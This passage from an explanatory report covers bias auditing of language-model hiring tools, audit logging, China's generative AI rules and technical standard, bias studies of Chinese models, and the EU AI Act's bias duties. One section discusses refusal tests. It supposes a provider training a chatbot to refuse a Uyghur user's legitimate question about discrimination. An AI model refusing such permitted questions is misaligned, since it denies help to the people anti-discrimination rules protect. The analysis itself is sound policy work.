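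This score detects only a bias towards White-sounding names. Later models often showed the opposite bias, so the auditor should keep a second score for that and raise the alarm when either score reaches 40. This keeps the total risk of a false alarm at 5%, but detection then takes about 56 disagreements, or 960 pairs. An ordinary test needs about 1,000 pairs for an 80% chance of finding the same gap, and the auditor can check the results only once.

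The stake affects which biases the test can detect. With multipliers of 1.3 and 0.7, the score tends to shrink unless at least 58% of disagreements go the same way. Llama 3.1 8B had a larger gap than GPT-3.5-turbo, but only about 60% of its disagreements favoured Black-sounding names. At that rate, the score would need about 210 disagreements to reach the alarm threshold of 20, but only about 150 with multipliers of 1.2 and 0.8. Chugg and colleagues avoid guessing the best stake by adjusting it after each result.

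The alarm can also come later if the model becomes biased after a long period of fairness. At a fixed stake of 0.3, a typical score falls to about 0.009 after 100 evenly split disagreements. If the model then became as biased as GPT-3.5-turbo, the alarm would take about 117 more disagreements instead of 45. The auditor can start a new score after each known change to the model, but each new score adds a 5% risk of a false alarm.

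The test also needs new pairs of CVs each time. If the model's settings make its answers repeatable, rerunning the fixed set would count the same evidence more than once. The employer therefore needs two sets of CVs, a fixed one for comparing results across dates and a growing one for the running score.

### What to log and who can see it

After an alarm or a complaint, an employer needs to know exactly what was running at the time. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) gives the example of a bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. Investigators need the model version, the prompt and the settings from that day, and the names of those who approved them. In many companies this information is scattered across emails, tickets and configuration files.

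An audit trail keeps monitoring results in one dated record. Each entry includes a short code calculated from its own contents and the previous entry's code, so if someone alters an old entry, the codes no longer match. The codes can't reveal events that nobody logged, and a person who controls the whole record could alter an entry and recalculate every code. Giving an outside party a copy of the latest code makes such a change much harder to hide.

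Ojewale and colleagues want companies to record who inspects the logs, and to favour metadata over full conversations. They leave the details of access to each organisation. For a hiring tool, this division seems sensible:

| Record | What it contains | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Versions | Model requested, model that answered, date, prompt, settings and filters | Technical staff, auditors and regulators |
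| Tests | Paired CVs, answers, gaps and margins of error | Testers and auditors, with the provider seeing results but not the secret test items |
| Decisions | Score, outcome and any change by a human reviewer | The few staff who handle appeals, and auditors |
| Group data | Sex, ethnicity, age or disability, stored under a code | Only the people who compare pass rates |
| Complaints and approvals | Who reported a problem, who investigated it and what they decided | Managers, auditors and regulators, with each applicant told the outcome of their own complaint |

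A version log would not have caught the change in Claude Fable 5.1, because its responses gave the same model name before and after. Employers therefore need to run the fixed pairs as well as keep the log. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* reports that infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak and went undetected for weeks.

### Monitoring without demographic data

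Many employers don't know their applicants' ethnicity, religion or disability, and in some places the law restricts collecting this information. Paired tests avoid the problem because the tester invents the applicants. The founders in Facchini's test were all fictional, so anyone can repeat it without using personal data.

The betting test can be run on decisions about real applicants, but this is harder because the auditor has to know which group each applicant belongs to. An employer can ask applicants to disclose their group voluntarily, but if those who fear discrimination are less likely to answer, the results may miss the people most affected.

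The employer could instead guess each person's group from their name or address, but wrong guesses usually make a gap look smaller. Suppose a tool passes 30% of a minority group and 40% of an equally large majority. If the guesses are wrong for 20% of each group, regardless of who passed, the pass rates appear to be 32% and 38%. The impact ratio then appears to be 0.84 instead of the true 0.75.

Guessing applicants' backgrounds from their names can also exaggerate a gap. If the tool reacts to names, it will treat minority applicants whose names suggest their background worse than other minority applicants, and the guesses will mostly identify the applicants it treats worse. Such estimates are useful for deciding where to look, but they are poor evidence that a tool is fair. They also create sensitive and possibly wrong records about people who never agreed to them.

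Publishing results for small groups can also compromise privacy. If an employer publishes a pass rate of zero for a group with two applicants, anyone who knows them learns that both failed. The employer can combine several months of results before publishing, but this delays finding problems.

### When to repeat an audit

Detecting a change costs very little. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues put hourly checks at an average of $0.52 per endpoint per year. Rerunning a bias test costs a little more. At $3 per million input tokens, the GPT-4.1 price used in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, testing 1,000 pairs of 1,000-token applications costs about $6, or $312 a year if the employer tests weekly. The main expense is probably staff time to write realistic CVs, investigate alarms and handle complaints.

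An annual audit is easy to schedule and enforce, but it can miss a change made the following week. Facchini prefers audits triggered by changes to the model. But somebody has to notice the change, and providers don't always announce it. The applicants or the job can also change while the model stays the same. European law requires monitoring of high-risk systems after release, and China ties some of its requirements to model updates.

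A workable schedule would combine the two approaches:

| What happens | What the employer does |
|---|---|
| The provider announces a replacement or retirement | Audits the new model before switching |
| The employer changes its prompt, search tool or filter | Reruns the paired tests on the whole product |
| A cheap check detects an unannounced change | Reruns the fixed pairs, then does a full audit if the gap has moved |
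| The running score or a complaint raises an alarm | Investigates that problem and retests after correcting it |
| Nothing happens for a year | Does a full audit anyway |

The first row depends on the provider giving enough notice. If a host redirects requests after three days, an employer may not have time to audit the replacement and would have to screen applicants another way in the meantime, such as by having people read the CVs.

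## What China requires of generative AI services

China has set numerical tests for generative AI services and expects providers to repeat their assessments after important model updates. The legal basis is a short anti-discrimination clause in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service Management* (2023), the country's first binding regulation on generative AI. The numbers are set out in a 2025 technical standard. Since April 2026, AI developers have also had to carry out ethics reviews.

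### The anti-discrimination clause

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, issued the Interim Measures with six other agencies. The measures took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 4(2) requires "effective measures" to prevent discrimination when designing algorithms, selecting training data, generating and optimising models, and providing the service. It names eight grounds of discrimination (ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation and health), but the list is not exhaustive.

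The four stages cover nearly every point where bias can enter. Skewed captions in an image dataset fall under selecting training data. A reward model that gives higher scores to warm reference letters for women falls under optimisation, and a system prompt that favours "young, energetic people" falls under providing the service. A provider therefore can't meet the duty just by filtering its data.

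The Interim Measures do not define discrimination, so it is unclear whether the clause covers disparate impact, such as when a rule against career breaks excludes more women than men. They do not define "effective" either. If a provider trains its model to treat names equally and a gap of two percentage points remains, the provider could argue that it made a reasonable effort, and a regulator could reply that the effort did not work.

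### What changed from the draft

The CAC published a stricter draft in April 2023, which Stanford University's DigiChina project translated as *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023). These are the changes that matter most for bias:

| Subject | April 2023 draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds of discrimination | Includes race, omits health | Includes health, omits race as a separate ground |
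| Output that discriminates by the user's race, nationality or sex | Banned (Article 12) | No such article |
| Profiling users from what they type | Banned unless another law allows it | No such ban |
| Training data | Provider must ensure accuracy, objectivity and diversity | Provider must take effective measures to improve them |
| Unlawful output | Provider must prevent a repeat within three months | Provider must stop it promptly, correct the problem and report it |
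| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan in serious cases | None of its own |

The most important loss is draft Article 12, which dealt directly with chatbots that answer men and women differently. OpenAI has tested for this behavior with user names. Under the final text, a regulator that objected to such a difference would have to treat it as a failure to take effective measures while providing the service.

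In *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, Sun and Zeng link several of the changes to comments from legal experts and companies such as Baidu and SenseTime. They describe a shift from requiring providers to achieve certain outcomes to requiring certain conduct, and defend it for training data because a provider that relies on the open web can't realistically guarantee objective data.

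That defence is convincing for training data but only partly convincing for draft Article 12. A provider can measure whether its service's answers change with the user's sex, so a duty to test for this would have been feasible. An absolute ban would have been much harder to meet, because a popular chatbot would break it many times a day even if it rarely stereotyped.

Sun and Zeng also say that providers no longer have to prevent unlawful output from recurring. But Article 14 still lists further training among the ways to correct a problem, so only the three-month deadline has clearly been removed.

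### Services outside the rules

The Interim Measures apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 2 excludes companies, universities and other organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. According to Sun and Zeng, an expert opinion published on the CAC's social media account also supports organisations supplying the technology to one another.

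The Interim Measures leave a large gap for allocative harm. If a bank builds its own language model to score job applicants, those applicants are not users of a public service, so the Measures do not apply. The same may be true if the bank buys the tool from a specialist supplier. Other Chinese laws still apply, but the bank doesn't have the specific duty in Article 4(2).

The bank's duties are less clear if it pastes CVs into a public chatbot. The opening of Article 4 covers both providing and using generative AI services, so the bank may have duties as a user. But the provider controls most of the stages in Article 4(2), such as selecting training data.

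### Filing, inspections and penalties

Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing for any service that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. The provider must also file any changes. Sun and Zeng cite a report that eleven companies had completed the filing and "received approval" by 4 September 2023, which suggests that filing works more like a licence than a simple registration.

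Whether a service must go through this process depends on its influence on the public, not its risk of discrimination. A general chatbot must, while an app that scores CVs for small shops might not have to, even though its bias could keep people from being hired.

Inspectors have much better access than most outside auditors. Under Article 19, a provider must explain where its training data came from, how much there is, how people labelled it and how the algorithm works. It must also give inspectors technical and data support. An inspector could therefore ask for the reward data and check whether raters preferred different answers for men and women.

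The penalties are modest unless another law sets heavier ones. Under Article 21, regulators first apply existing laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. If those laws contain no penalty for the violation, regulators can issue a warning, criticise the provider publicly or order a correction. They can suspend the service if the provider refuses to make the correction or the case is serious. For a large chatbot, suspension would cost far more than the draft's maximum fine of 100,000 yuan, or about $15,000.

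### The technical standard

The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) sets out the tests for discrimination that Article 4(2) lacks. The standard, numbered GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks it as recommended, so it is not binding by itself. But its introduction connects it to filing, testing and evaluation, and a provider that wants approval has good reason to follow it.

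Appendix A of the standard lists 31 safety risks. Nine of them are kinds of discriminatory content, one for each of the eight grounds in Article 4(2) and one for anything else. The other 22 include subversion, pornography, copyright infringement and violations of privacy. An assessor who followed the standard would make these checks:

| Check | Minimum size | Pass mark | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
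| Each data source, before and after collection | Not stated | No more than 5% illegal or unhealthy content | Main text |
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items for each type, such as text or images | 96% free of listed risks | Appendix B |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | 98% free of listed risks | Appendix B |
| Model output, checked once by people and once by software | 1,000 questions each time | 90% free of listed risks | Pass mark in main text, size in Appendix B |
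| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused | Appendix B |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 | No more than 5% refused | Appendix B |

Both appendices are labeled "for reference", so the standard presents the sample sizes and most of the pass marks as suggested methods. But the main text uses Appendix A's list of 31 risks to define both "illegal and unhealthy" data and the qualified rate, which is the share of sampled output that contains none of those risks.

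The assessor would begin with the data sources, which can be websites, suppliers or open datasets. The 5% limit applies to 29 of the risks combined, so a forum where 4% of posts insulted people from one province would pass if it had no other problems. The provider would still have to filter out the insults, because the main text requires providers to filter all training data.

The standard also requires several sources for each language and each type of data, and a reasonable mix of domestic and foreign material. Using varied sources doesn't guarantee that the data represents a diversity of people. A provider could use a hundred websites that all mention far more men than women, as the Common Crawl samples did.

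For filtering, Appendix B recommends that providers keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords and update it at least once a week. The library should include at least 100 keywords for each kind of discrimination and at least 200 for each political or public-order risk. The minimum for all nine kinds of discrimination is therefore only 900 keywords, or 9% of a 10,000-keyword library. A keyword filter that catches slurs can also remove a victim's account of being called one.

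The provider also writes a bank of questions for testing the model's output and updates it at least once a month. The bank needs at least 2,000 questions, including at least 50 on each kind of discrimination.

The refusal tests are one of the standard's best features because they stop a provider from avoiding discriminatory answers through needless refusals. The bank of questions that the model should answer has at least 20 questions on each of 13 subjects, including gender, age, health and ethnicity. The model fails if it refuses more than 15 of 300 questions sampled from this bank.

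### How pooling hides discrimination

The 90% pass mark applies to all 31 risks together, so a model can do very badly on discrimination and still pass. Suppose a provider writes 2,000 questions and includes the minimum of 50 on each of the nine kinds of discrimination:

questions on discrimination = 9 × 50 = 450

expected number in a sample of 1,000 = 1,000 × 450 / 2,000 = 225

The pass mark is 90% of 1,000 questions, so a model that answers every other question correctly can fail 100 of the 225 questions on discrimination, or about 44%, and still pass.

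The problem is worse for a single kind of discrimination, which would have about 25 questions in the sample. A model that gave a discriminatory answer to every question about gender would score 97.5%. It could do the same for age, health and region and still score 90%.

A provider can also reduce the effect of discrimination questions on the overall score by adding more questions about other subjects. If 450 of the 10,000 questions in a bank concern discrimination, a sample of 1,000 would contain about 45 of them. A model that failed all 45 but answered the rest acceptably would score 95.5%.

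These are the worst cases the rules allow, and they don't show how real models perform. A provider would have other reasons to fix a model that insulted women in every answer. But a regulator who saw only the total could not tell a model with a few scattered failures from one that consistently demeaned a single group.

The obvious remedy is a separate pass mark for each kind of discrimination. This would require more questions, because a pass rate of around 90% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points when it is based on 25 answers. Asking 100 questions on each of the nine kinds would reduce the margin to about 6 points. The provider would then need 900 questions on discrimination, which is still fewer than the 1,000 that the standard already requires people to check by hand.

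### Discriminatory content and unequal treatment

The standard also tests for discriminatory content one answer at a time, a weakness that a separate pass mark would not fix. The reference letters for Kelly and Joseph would both qualify, so a model could write thousands like them and get a qualified rate of 100%.

The same problem arises when a model makes decisions. If it gives an applicant from Shanghai 78 points and an otherwise identical applicant from Gansu 71, neither score is discriminatory content. An assessor would see the difference only in a paired test, which the standard does not require. The test for regional discrimination would instead catch an answer that called people from Gansu lazy.

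The standard lets a provider write its own questions and criteria for recognising each risk, so a provider could add paired tests. It could, for example, count a pair of reference letters as a failure if they differed in a stereotyped way. But this would make its test harder to pass, so few providers are likely to do it unless regulators ask.

Like OpenAI's tests for harmful content, the output test also leaves out the product's other software, so it misses bias that a filter adds.

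The standard deals better with change over time because it requires regular monitoring, prompt correction of problems and a procedure for repeating the provider's in-house assessment after important updates. Assessors look for a record of each repeat assessment. The procedure applies when a provider replaces one model with another. But the standard does not define an "important" update, so a provider might decide that a new system prompt or filter doesn't count.

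### Ethics review

On 3 April 2026, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other agencies issued trial rules on ethics review for AI. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* gives a full translation. Companies, universities and hospitals whose AI work may pose ethical risks must set up an ethics committee, which reviews each project or passes it to an outside service centre. Reviewers normally have 30 days to approve the project, ask for changes or reject it.

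Article 15(2) makes fairness one of six subjects of the review. Reviewers consider whether the developer's choice of training data and system design is reasonable. They also check for measures against bias and discrimination, including in how the system allocates resources and opportunities. The rules therefore come much closer to covering allocative harm than the technical standard does. They are not limited to public services, so they could apply to the bank that builds its own hiring model.

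The fairness review has no required test, sample size or pass mark, and the developer's own committee usually carries it out. The rules cover research, development and similar activities, so an employer that buys a finished tool may not need a review.

Some projects also need a second review by outside experts. These include models that can influence public opinion and highly autonomous systems that make decisions involving safety or health, but not hiring or lending tools. Under Article 26, a project can skip the second review if its filing as a generative AI service already covers ethical requirements, so a public chatbot may get no separate expert review of its fairness.

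Follow-up reviews normally happen at least once a year, or every six months for projects on the list. Providers can replace a model much faster than that, as Google did with Gemini 3.7 Flash. Project leaders must also report changes in risk, which could trigger an earlier review if they recognise that a new model changes the risk of bias.

Geopolitechs presents the rules as a move from controlling content towards an ethics system that companies can apply and outsiders can audit. It also praises the support for smaller companies, which can use service centres instead of building their own expertise. Its description of the procedure is fair, but it seems too generous about the fairness criteria, because two committees could legitimately disagree about whether a developer's choice of data was "reasonable".

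TC260 (2026), the committee that also manages the technical standard, published the guideline TC260-005 on 19 May 2026. It sets out nine principles for AI applications, one of which is to eliminate prejudice and discrimination. Its audience includes people who use AI at work as well as developers and service providers, so it also addresses employers that use hiring tools they bought. But it is a reference document, and TC260's official summary includes no method for measuring bias.

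### Courts and enforcement

In September 2026, China's highest court, the Supreme People's Court, told judges how to handle disputes involving AI. According to its announcement, *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》* (2026), China still has no dedicated AI law, so the court relies on existing laws such as the Civil Code. One of the court's principles is to prevent and eliminate algorithmic discrimination.

Under the specific rule on discrimination, a business may be liable if its algorithm offers consumers different prices or terms for the same product without a good reason and this harms them (Xinhua, *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes*, 2026). The rule covers unequal treatment, which the technical standard does not test for, but it protects consumers, not job applicants.

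People harmed by a stereotype would also find it hard to use the rule on generated content. The Supreme People's Court makes a provider liable if it fails to act promptly after someone reports output that violates their rights, such as their reputation or privacy. The report must include initial evidence and the person's real identity. This suits someone whom a chatbot falsely calls a thief, but not women in general when a chatbot repeatedly describes them as less capable leaders.

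Chinese regulators have been very active, but mostly on subjects other than discrimination. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reported that a national campaign had removed over 5.61 million pieces of content and acted against more than 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps. The campaign targeted false information, violent or vulgar content, impersonation and harm to minors. According to China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026), labelling rules for AI-generated content and new sector-specific rules drove enforcement that year.

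There appears to be no public case of the CAC punishing a provider for discriminatory output. Regulators could still be demanding changes during filing without publishing anything. Without public cases, outsiders can't tell what counts as a failure to take "effective measures", and providers have no precedents to follow.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the Standardization Administration of China's standard, doubts that the government can enforce the standard's stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and update their models so quickly. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek were among the organisations that drafted the standard. Their involvement probably made the tests more practical, but it also gave them a say in how hard the tests would be.

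### Bias in Chinese models

Recent tests have found considerable bias in Chinese models. The clearest evidence concerns region, one of the grounds in Article 4(2). *Evaluating Regional Bias in LLMs From Abstract Stereotype to Concrete Social Decision-Making* (Di, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested three Chinese and three American models. The models rated people from China's 34 provincial-level regions on eight traits, such as trustworthiness and ambition, then chose between two otherwise identical candidates from different regions in nine situations, including university admission, hiring and dating. Each model made 10,098 choices, covering every pair of regions in both orders, and the researchers repeated the whole test five times.

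For each task, they calculated how often a model chose each region and how widely those rates varied. A spread of 0 means that the model chose every region equally often. A model that ranked all 34 regions in a fixed order and always chose the higher one would have a spread of 0.30, while random choices would give about 0.06 or less. These are averages across the traits and tasks:

| Model | Spread in trait ratings (1–5 scale) | Spread in choices |
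|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (Chinese) | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (Chinese) | 0.64 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus (Chinese) | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (American) | 0.49 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.4 (American) | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (American) | 0.43 | 0.28 |

All six models came close to ranking regions in a fixed order. In 20 of the 54 combinations of model and task, the model always chose one region and never chose another. Richer regions with better internet access tended to rank higher, especially for jobs. A hiring tool that behaved this way would add to the disadvantages of applicants from poorer provinces.

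The models had to choose someone, so even a slight preference could produce a rate of 0% or 100%. The test is therefore much better at showing which regions the models favour than how strongly they favour them. Real applicants also differ in qualifications, which might outweigh a slight preference for a region.

The table's two columns help in judging China's standard. Claude Sonnet 5 varied its trait ratings least, yet its choices were as uneven as any model's. GLM-5.2 showed the opposite pattern, although the differences in the second column are small. A model can evidently express fairly mild stereotypes about regions and still choose between people almost entirely by where they come from, so testing what a model says about regions is a poor substitute for testing how it treats people from them.

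The Chinese models' choices were about as uneven as the American models', so there is no sign that Article 4(2) has made Chinese models fairer in this respect. But this comparison is only weak evidence about the rules' effect, because the models differ in many other ways and Di and colleagues did not compare versions from before and after the rules.

Bias also appears in how models estimate public opinion. In *Social Bias in Chinese Large Language Models under Social Media Expressions*, Zhou (2026) asked six models to estimate how many people hold each of 73 stereotypes about gender, region or occupation, from 1 (almost nobody) to 5 (almost everyone). The models also rated a version of each stereotype about a different group. All six rated the original stereotypes as more widely held on average, with gaps ranging from 0.84 points for MiMo-V2.5 to 2.08 for Qwen3.7-Max. The gap for GPT-5.5,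 the only American model, was 1.53.

A gap like this may not be a fault, because if many people believe a stereotype about women, an unbiased model should report that. Zhou chose the question because when models were asked to rate how plausible the stereotypes were, they gave 80% of them one of the two lowest scores, which left little variation to measure. The results show that the models have learned the stereotypes, but not that they would apply them.

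When Zhou rewrote the stereotypes with slang and emoji, five of the six models gave significantly lower estimates, and sarcasm produced larger drops in most of them. A provider that writes all its test questions in formal Chinese may therefore learn little about how its model handles social media posts. The standard's keyword checks can also miss sarcastic insults, which can consist entirely of words of praise.

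Gender bias can depend on features of the Chinese language. Written Chinese has a default word for "they" (他们) and a feminine one (她们). *Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs with Gendered Pronouns* (2025) tested ten models with 240 social groups and found that several models produced more toxic output after the feminine form. A bank of questions translated from English would miss this, because English has only one word for "they".

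There is much less evidence about ethnic minorities. *Multi-Reward GRPO Fine-Tuning for De-biasing Large Language Models* (2025) describes Chinese datasets for measuring bias as extremely limited, particularly for ethnic stereotypes and regional discrimination. The regional tests of 2026 have begun to fill the regional gap, but they provide little evidence of how a model treats a Tibetan or Uyghur applicant, because a person's province does not reliably indicate their ethnicity.

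### Equality and political control

The duty to prevent discrimination is in the second paragraph of Article 4. The first paragraph requires content to follow "core socialist values" and bans, among other things, separatism, harm to the national image and the promotion of ethnic hatred or discrimination. The two paragraphs often support each other, as when a model complies with both by refusing to write propaganda against an ethnic minority.

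The duty to prevent discrimination in Article 4(2) can conflict with the ban on content that harms the national image or undermines national unity when a user asks about discrimination that already exists. Suppose a Uyghur user asks a chatbot how to complain about a hotel that turned him away because of his ethnicity. A useful answer has to accept that this happens in China. A cautious provider might worry that such an answer violates the ban, and train the model to refuse. The refusals would mainly affect the people Article 4(2) is supposed to protect.

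The standard offers some protection, because ethnicity is one of the subjects a model should be willing to discuss. But pooling weakens this test too. If 20 of the 500 questions concern ethnicity, a sample of 300 contains about 12, and a model that refused only those would still pass, with a refusal rate of 4%. The provider can also avoid the conflict by choosing easy questions, such as ones about traditional festivals.

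The standard's accuracy rule could create a similar problem. It requires providers to bring output closer to common scientific knowledge and "mainstream perception". This should reduce errors on most questions, but the mainstream perception of a minority may be a stereotype, and members of the group may describe their lives quite differently.

The Standardization Administration of China's standard recommends test questions in every language that a service supports, but sets no minimum number for each one. A provider could therefore test Tibetan with only a handful of questions. It could also avoid testing Tibetan by not supporting it, which would leave people who mainly use Tibetan without a service in their own language.

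## What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, classifies AI systems by their use. Its main duties on bias cover "high-risk" uses such as hiring and lending, so they would apply to a bank that builds its own tool for scoring job applicants. They do little about a public chatbot that stereotypes people, whereas China's duty to prevent discrimination applies mainly to services offered to the public. In July 2026 the EU postponed the Act's main bias duties until December 2027 at the earliest.

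### When a generative system is high-risk

The Act classifies a system by its intended purpose, which is the use its provider describes in the instructions and marketing. A model is high-risk inside a product sold for judging job applicants, but a general chatbot built on the same model is not high-risk just because someone could use it that way. An annex to the Act lists the high-risk uses. The entry on hiring, reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex I*, includes placing targeted job adverts, filtering applications and evaluating candidates.

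The European Commission's *Employment* gives examples that show where the line runs:

| What the system does | High-risk? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Helps an applicant tailor a CV to a job | No | The applicant controls it, not the employer |
| Flags discriminatory wording in job adverts | No | It does not select people |
| Checks a professional licence against an official register | Exempt | Narrow task with a factual answer |
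| Sorts the information in CVs into a searchable database | Exempt | The Commission sees no material effect on selection |
| Searches CV databases and produces a shortlist | Yes | It decides whom recruiters see |
| Scores or ranks applicants for a recruiter | Yes | The ranking is a main input to the decision |

The last system stays high-risk even if the recruiter can overrule it. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, human involvement alone does not change the classification under the Commission's draft guidelines. This is consistent with the experiments in which people largely followed a biased tool's advice.

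*High risk AI systems*, by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, explains that the exemption for narrow tasks never covers a system that profiles individuals. The CV database still seems a doubtful example of a narrow task, because recruiters who search it may never find people with foreign qualifications if the software fails to recognise those qualifications.

Article 25 of the amended Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), makes an employer the provider of a high-risk system if it turns a general chatbot into a tool for scoring applicants. The employer then has the provider's duties as well as its own. The original provider has to cooperate, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, lists what this includes, such as documentation, known failure modes and technical access for testing.

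The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly stating that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. The employer would then have to explain and correct a model it cannot inspect. Buying a finished hiring tool is safer, because the vendor is the provider and the Act requires a written agreement between the vendor and whoever supplies the model. It is less clear what happens when a recruiter pastes a few CVs into a chatbot.

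### What the provider must do about bias

The main rule on bias is in Article 10 of the AI Act, as amended. Providers of high-risk systems must examine their training, validation and testing data for biases that are likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to unlawful discrimination. They must also take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases, and identify gaps in the data that prevent them from complying.

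The data must be "sufficiently representative" for the intended purpose, with appropriate statistical properties for the people on whom the system will be used. It must also take account of the place and setting. These requirements partly specify which population the data should represent, which a bare duty to use representative data would not do. For a tool that screens nurses in Germany, that population would presumably be people who apply for nursing jobs there. A model can still learn stereotypes from representative data, so the duty to look for bias and correct it matters more.

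Article 10 suits a model built for one purpose better than it suits a generative model. A vendor that rents a language model can't inspect the model's training text, and nobody chose that text to represent a particular group, such as German nurses. The vendor can examine its own fine-tuning examples and test data, but it is unsettled how much further its duty extends. Article 10 also concerns data sets, but a system prompt or search tool can add bias without any training.

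Other parts of the Act fill some of these gaps. Article 9 requires the provider to identify foreseeable risks to fundamental rights and to test the system before release, against measures and thresholds chosen in advance. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state, where appropriate, how the system performs for specific groups of people. A provider that took these duties seriously would run paired tests on the whole product and give employers the results. But the Act doesn't mention paired tests, and a provider could argue that a stereotype benchmark was enough.

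Article 15 requires providers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which biased output influences later input. appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* gives the example of a hiring assistant that disadvantages one group and then learns from its own decisions.

Many products built on language models keep the model fixed between versions, so this rule would often not apply to them. A tool that looks up past hires as examples could create the same loop without changing the model, and it is unclear whether that counts as learning. The rule also does not cover a company that trains a new model on web pages full of other models' output. If that company is building a high-risk system, however, Article 10 applies and calls for particular attention to outputs that influence later inputs.

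After a system is released, Article 72 requires its provider to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its lifetime, and to check that it still meets the requirements. For models that change, this continuous monitoring is more suitable than an annual audit. A provider with many customers could also notice if its tool was rejecting the same people across all of them.

The monitoring duty is weakest on what the provider has to measure. The 2026 amendments removed the Commission's power to impose a binding template for monitoring plans. The Commission will instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the hiring rules apply. One provider may therefore track pass rates by sex and ethnicity while another tracks only crashes and complaints.

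### What the employer must do

An employer that uses a high-risk hiring tool has its own duties under Article 26. It must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to competent people with the authority to act, and keep automatically generated logs for at least six months. If it controls the input data, it must make sure the data is relevant and sufficiently representative. It must also tell applicants that it is using the system on them.

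The employer must also monitor the tool "on the basis of the instructions for use". If it has reason to think that the tool threatens people's fundamental rights, it must tell the provider and the authorities and stop using the tool. Article 26 does not expressly require the employer to compare pass rates between groups. If the instructions don't include this comparison, an employer could follow them and never find out that it was rejecting minority applicants more often.

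Some organisations must also assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. Article 27 requires them to list the groups likely to be affected, the specific risks to those groups, and the steps they will take if those risks materialise. They must report the results to the authorities and update the assessment when circumstances change.

This duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. It does not cover ordinary private employers, so a bank would have to assess the model that scores its borrowers but not, as a rule, the one that scores its job applicants. Recital 96, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, lists education, healthcare and housing among public services. A private hospital would therefore probably have to assess its hiring tool while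 a carmaker would not, although applicants to both seem to need the same protection.

### The postponement

The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the start of the high-risk duties:

| Type of system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

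The high-risk rules do not apply to a tool already on the market before they take effect for it, unless its design later changes significantly. The vendor can keep selling new copies under this exemption. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

This gives vendors a reason to release hiring tools before December 2027. For tools built on someone else's language model, the advantage may not last, because three of the four models in Facchini's audit were withdrawn or could no longer be accessed in the original way within a year. The amendments do not settle whether replacing the model counts as a significant change of design. If it doesn't, a tool could stay exempt for years even after the model, which largely determines its bias, was replaced.

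The EU delayed the duties because technical standards, guidance and national authorities were all late. Providers would have had to guess what "sufficiently representative" means, and might have paid for the work twice. The argument against the delay is that employers already use these tools, so applicants must wait another 16 months for the new protection. In a joint opinion on the proposal, the EU's data protection authorities supported the aim of solving practical problems but warned against lowering the protection of fundamental rights, according to Mondaq.

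The EU's argument for delay is good for Article 10, which is vague enough to need a standard, but much weaker for duties that don't need one. Even without a standard, an employer can tell applicants about a tool, keep its logs and switch it off when it appears to discriminate. The EU could have kept the original date for these duties.

### Testing by ethnicity under Article 4a

A new provision of the AI Act, Article 4a, makes it easier to look for bias. European data protection law forbids organisations to process "special categories" of personal data, including ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. The original AI Act created an exception for finding and correcting bias, but only for providers of high-risk systems. Article 4a extends it to deployers and to other AI systems and models. Sex and age are not special categories, so an employer doesn't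 need Article 4a to compare pass rates for women and men.

Suppose an employer wants to know whether its screening tool disadvantages ethnic minorities. It must show that using ethnicity data is strictly necessary to find or correct a bias that could harm people's rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. It must also meet six conditions:

| Condition | What the employer could do |
|---|---|
| Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective | Run paired tests with invented applicants first, and note what they cannot detect |
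| Limits on reuse, and state-of-the-art security | Store ethnicity under a code, away from names |
| Strict, documented control of access | Let only the people who compare pass rates open the file |
| No transfer to other parties or access by them | Keep the records in-house |
| Deletion once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first | Set a deletion date before collecting anything |
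| Written reasons | Record why the data was strictly necessary and why other data would not do |

The first condition is easier to meet than it looks, because paired tests don't detect disparate impact from neutral rules and the employer therefore also needs results for real people. Guessing ethnicity from names would not avoid the conditions, since the EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that data that indirectly reveals a sensitive trait can itself be sensitive.

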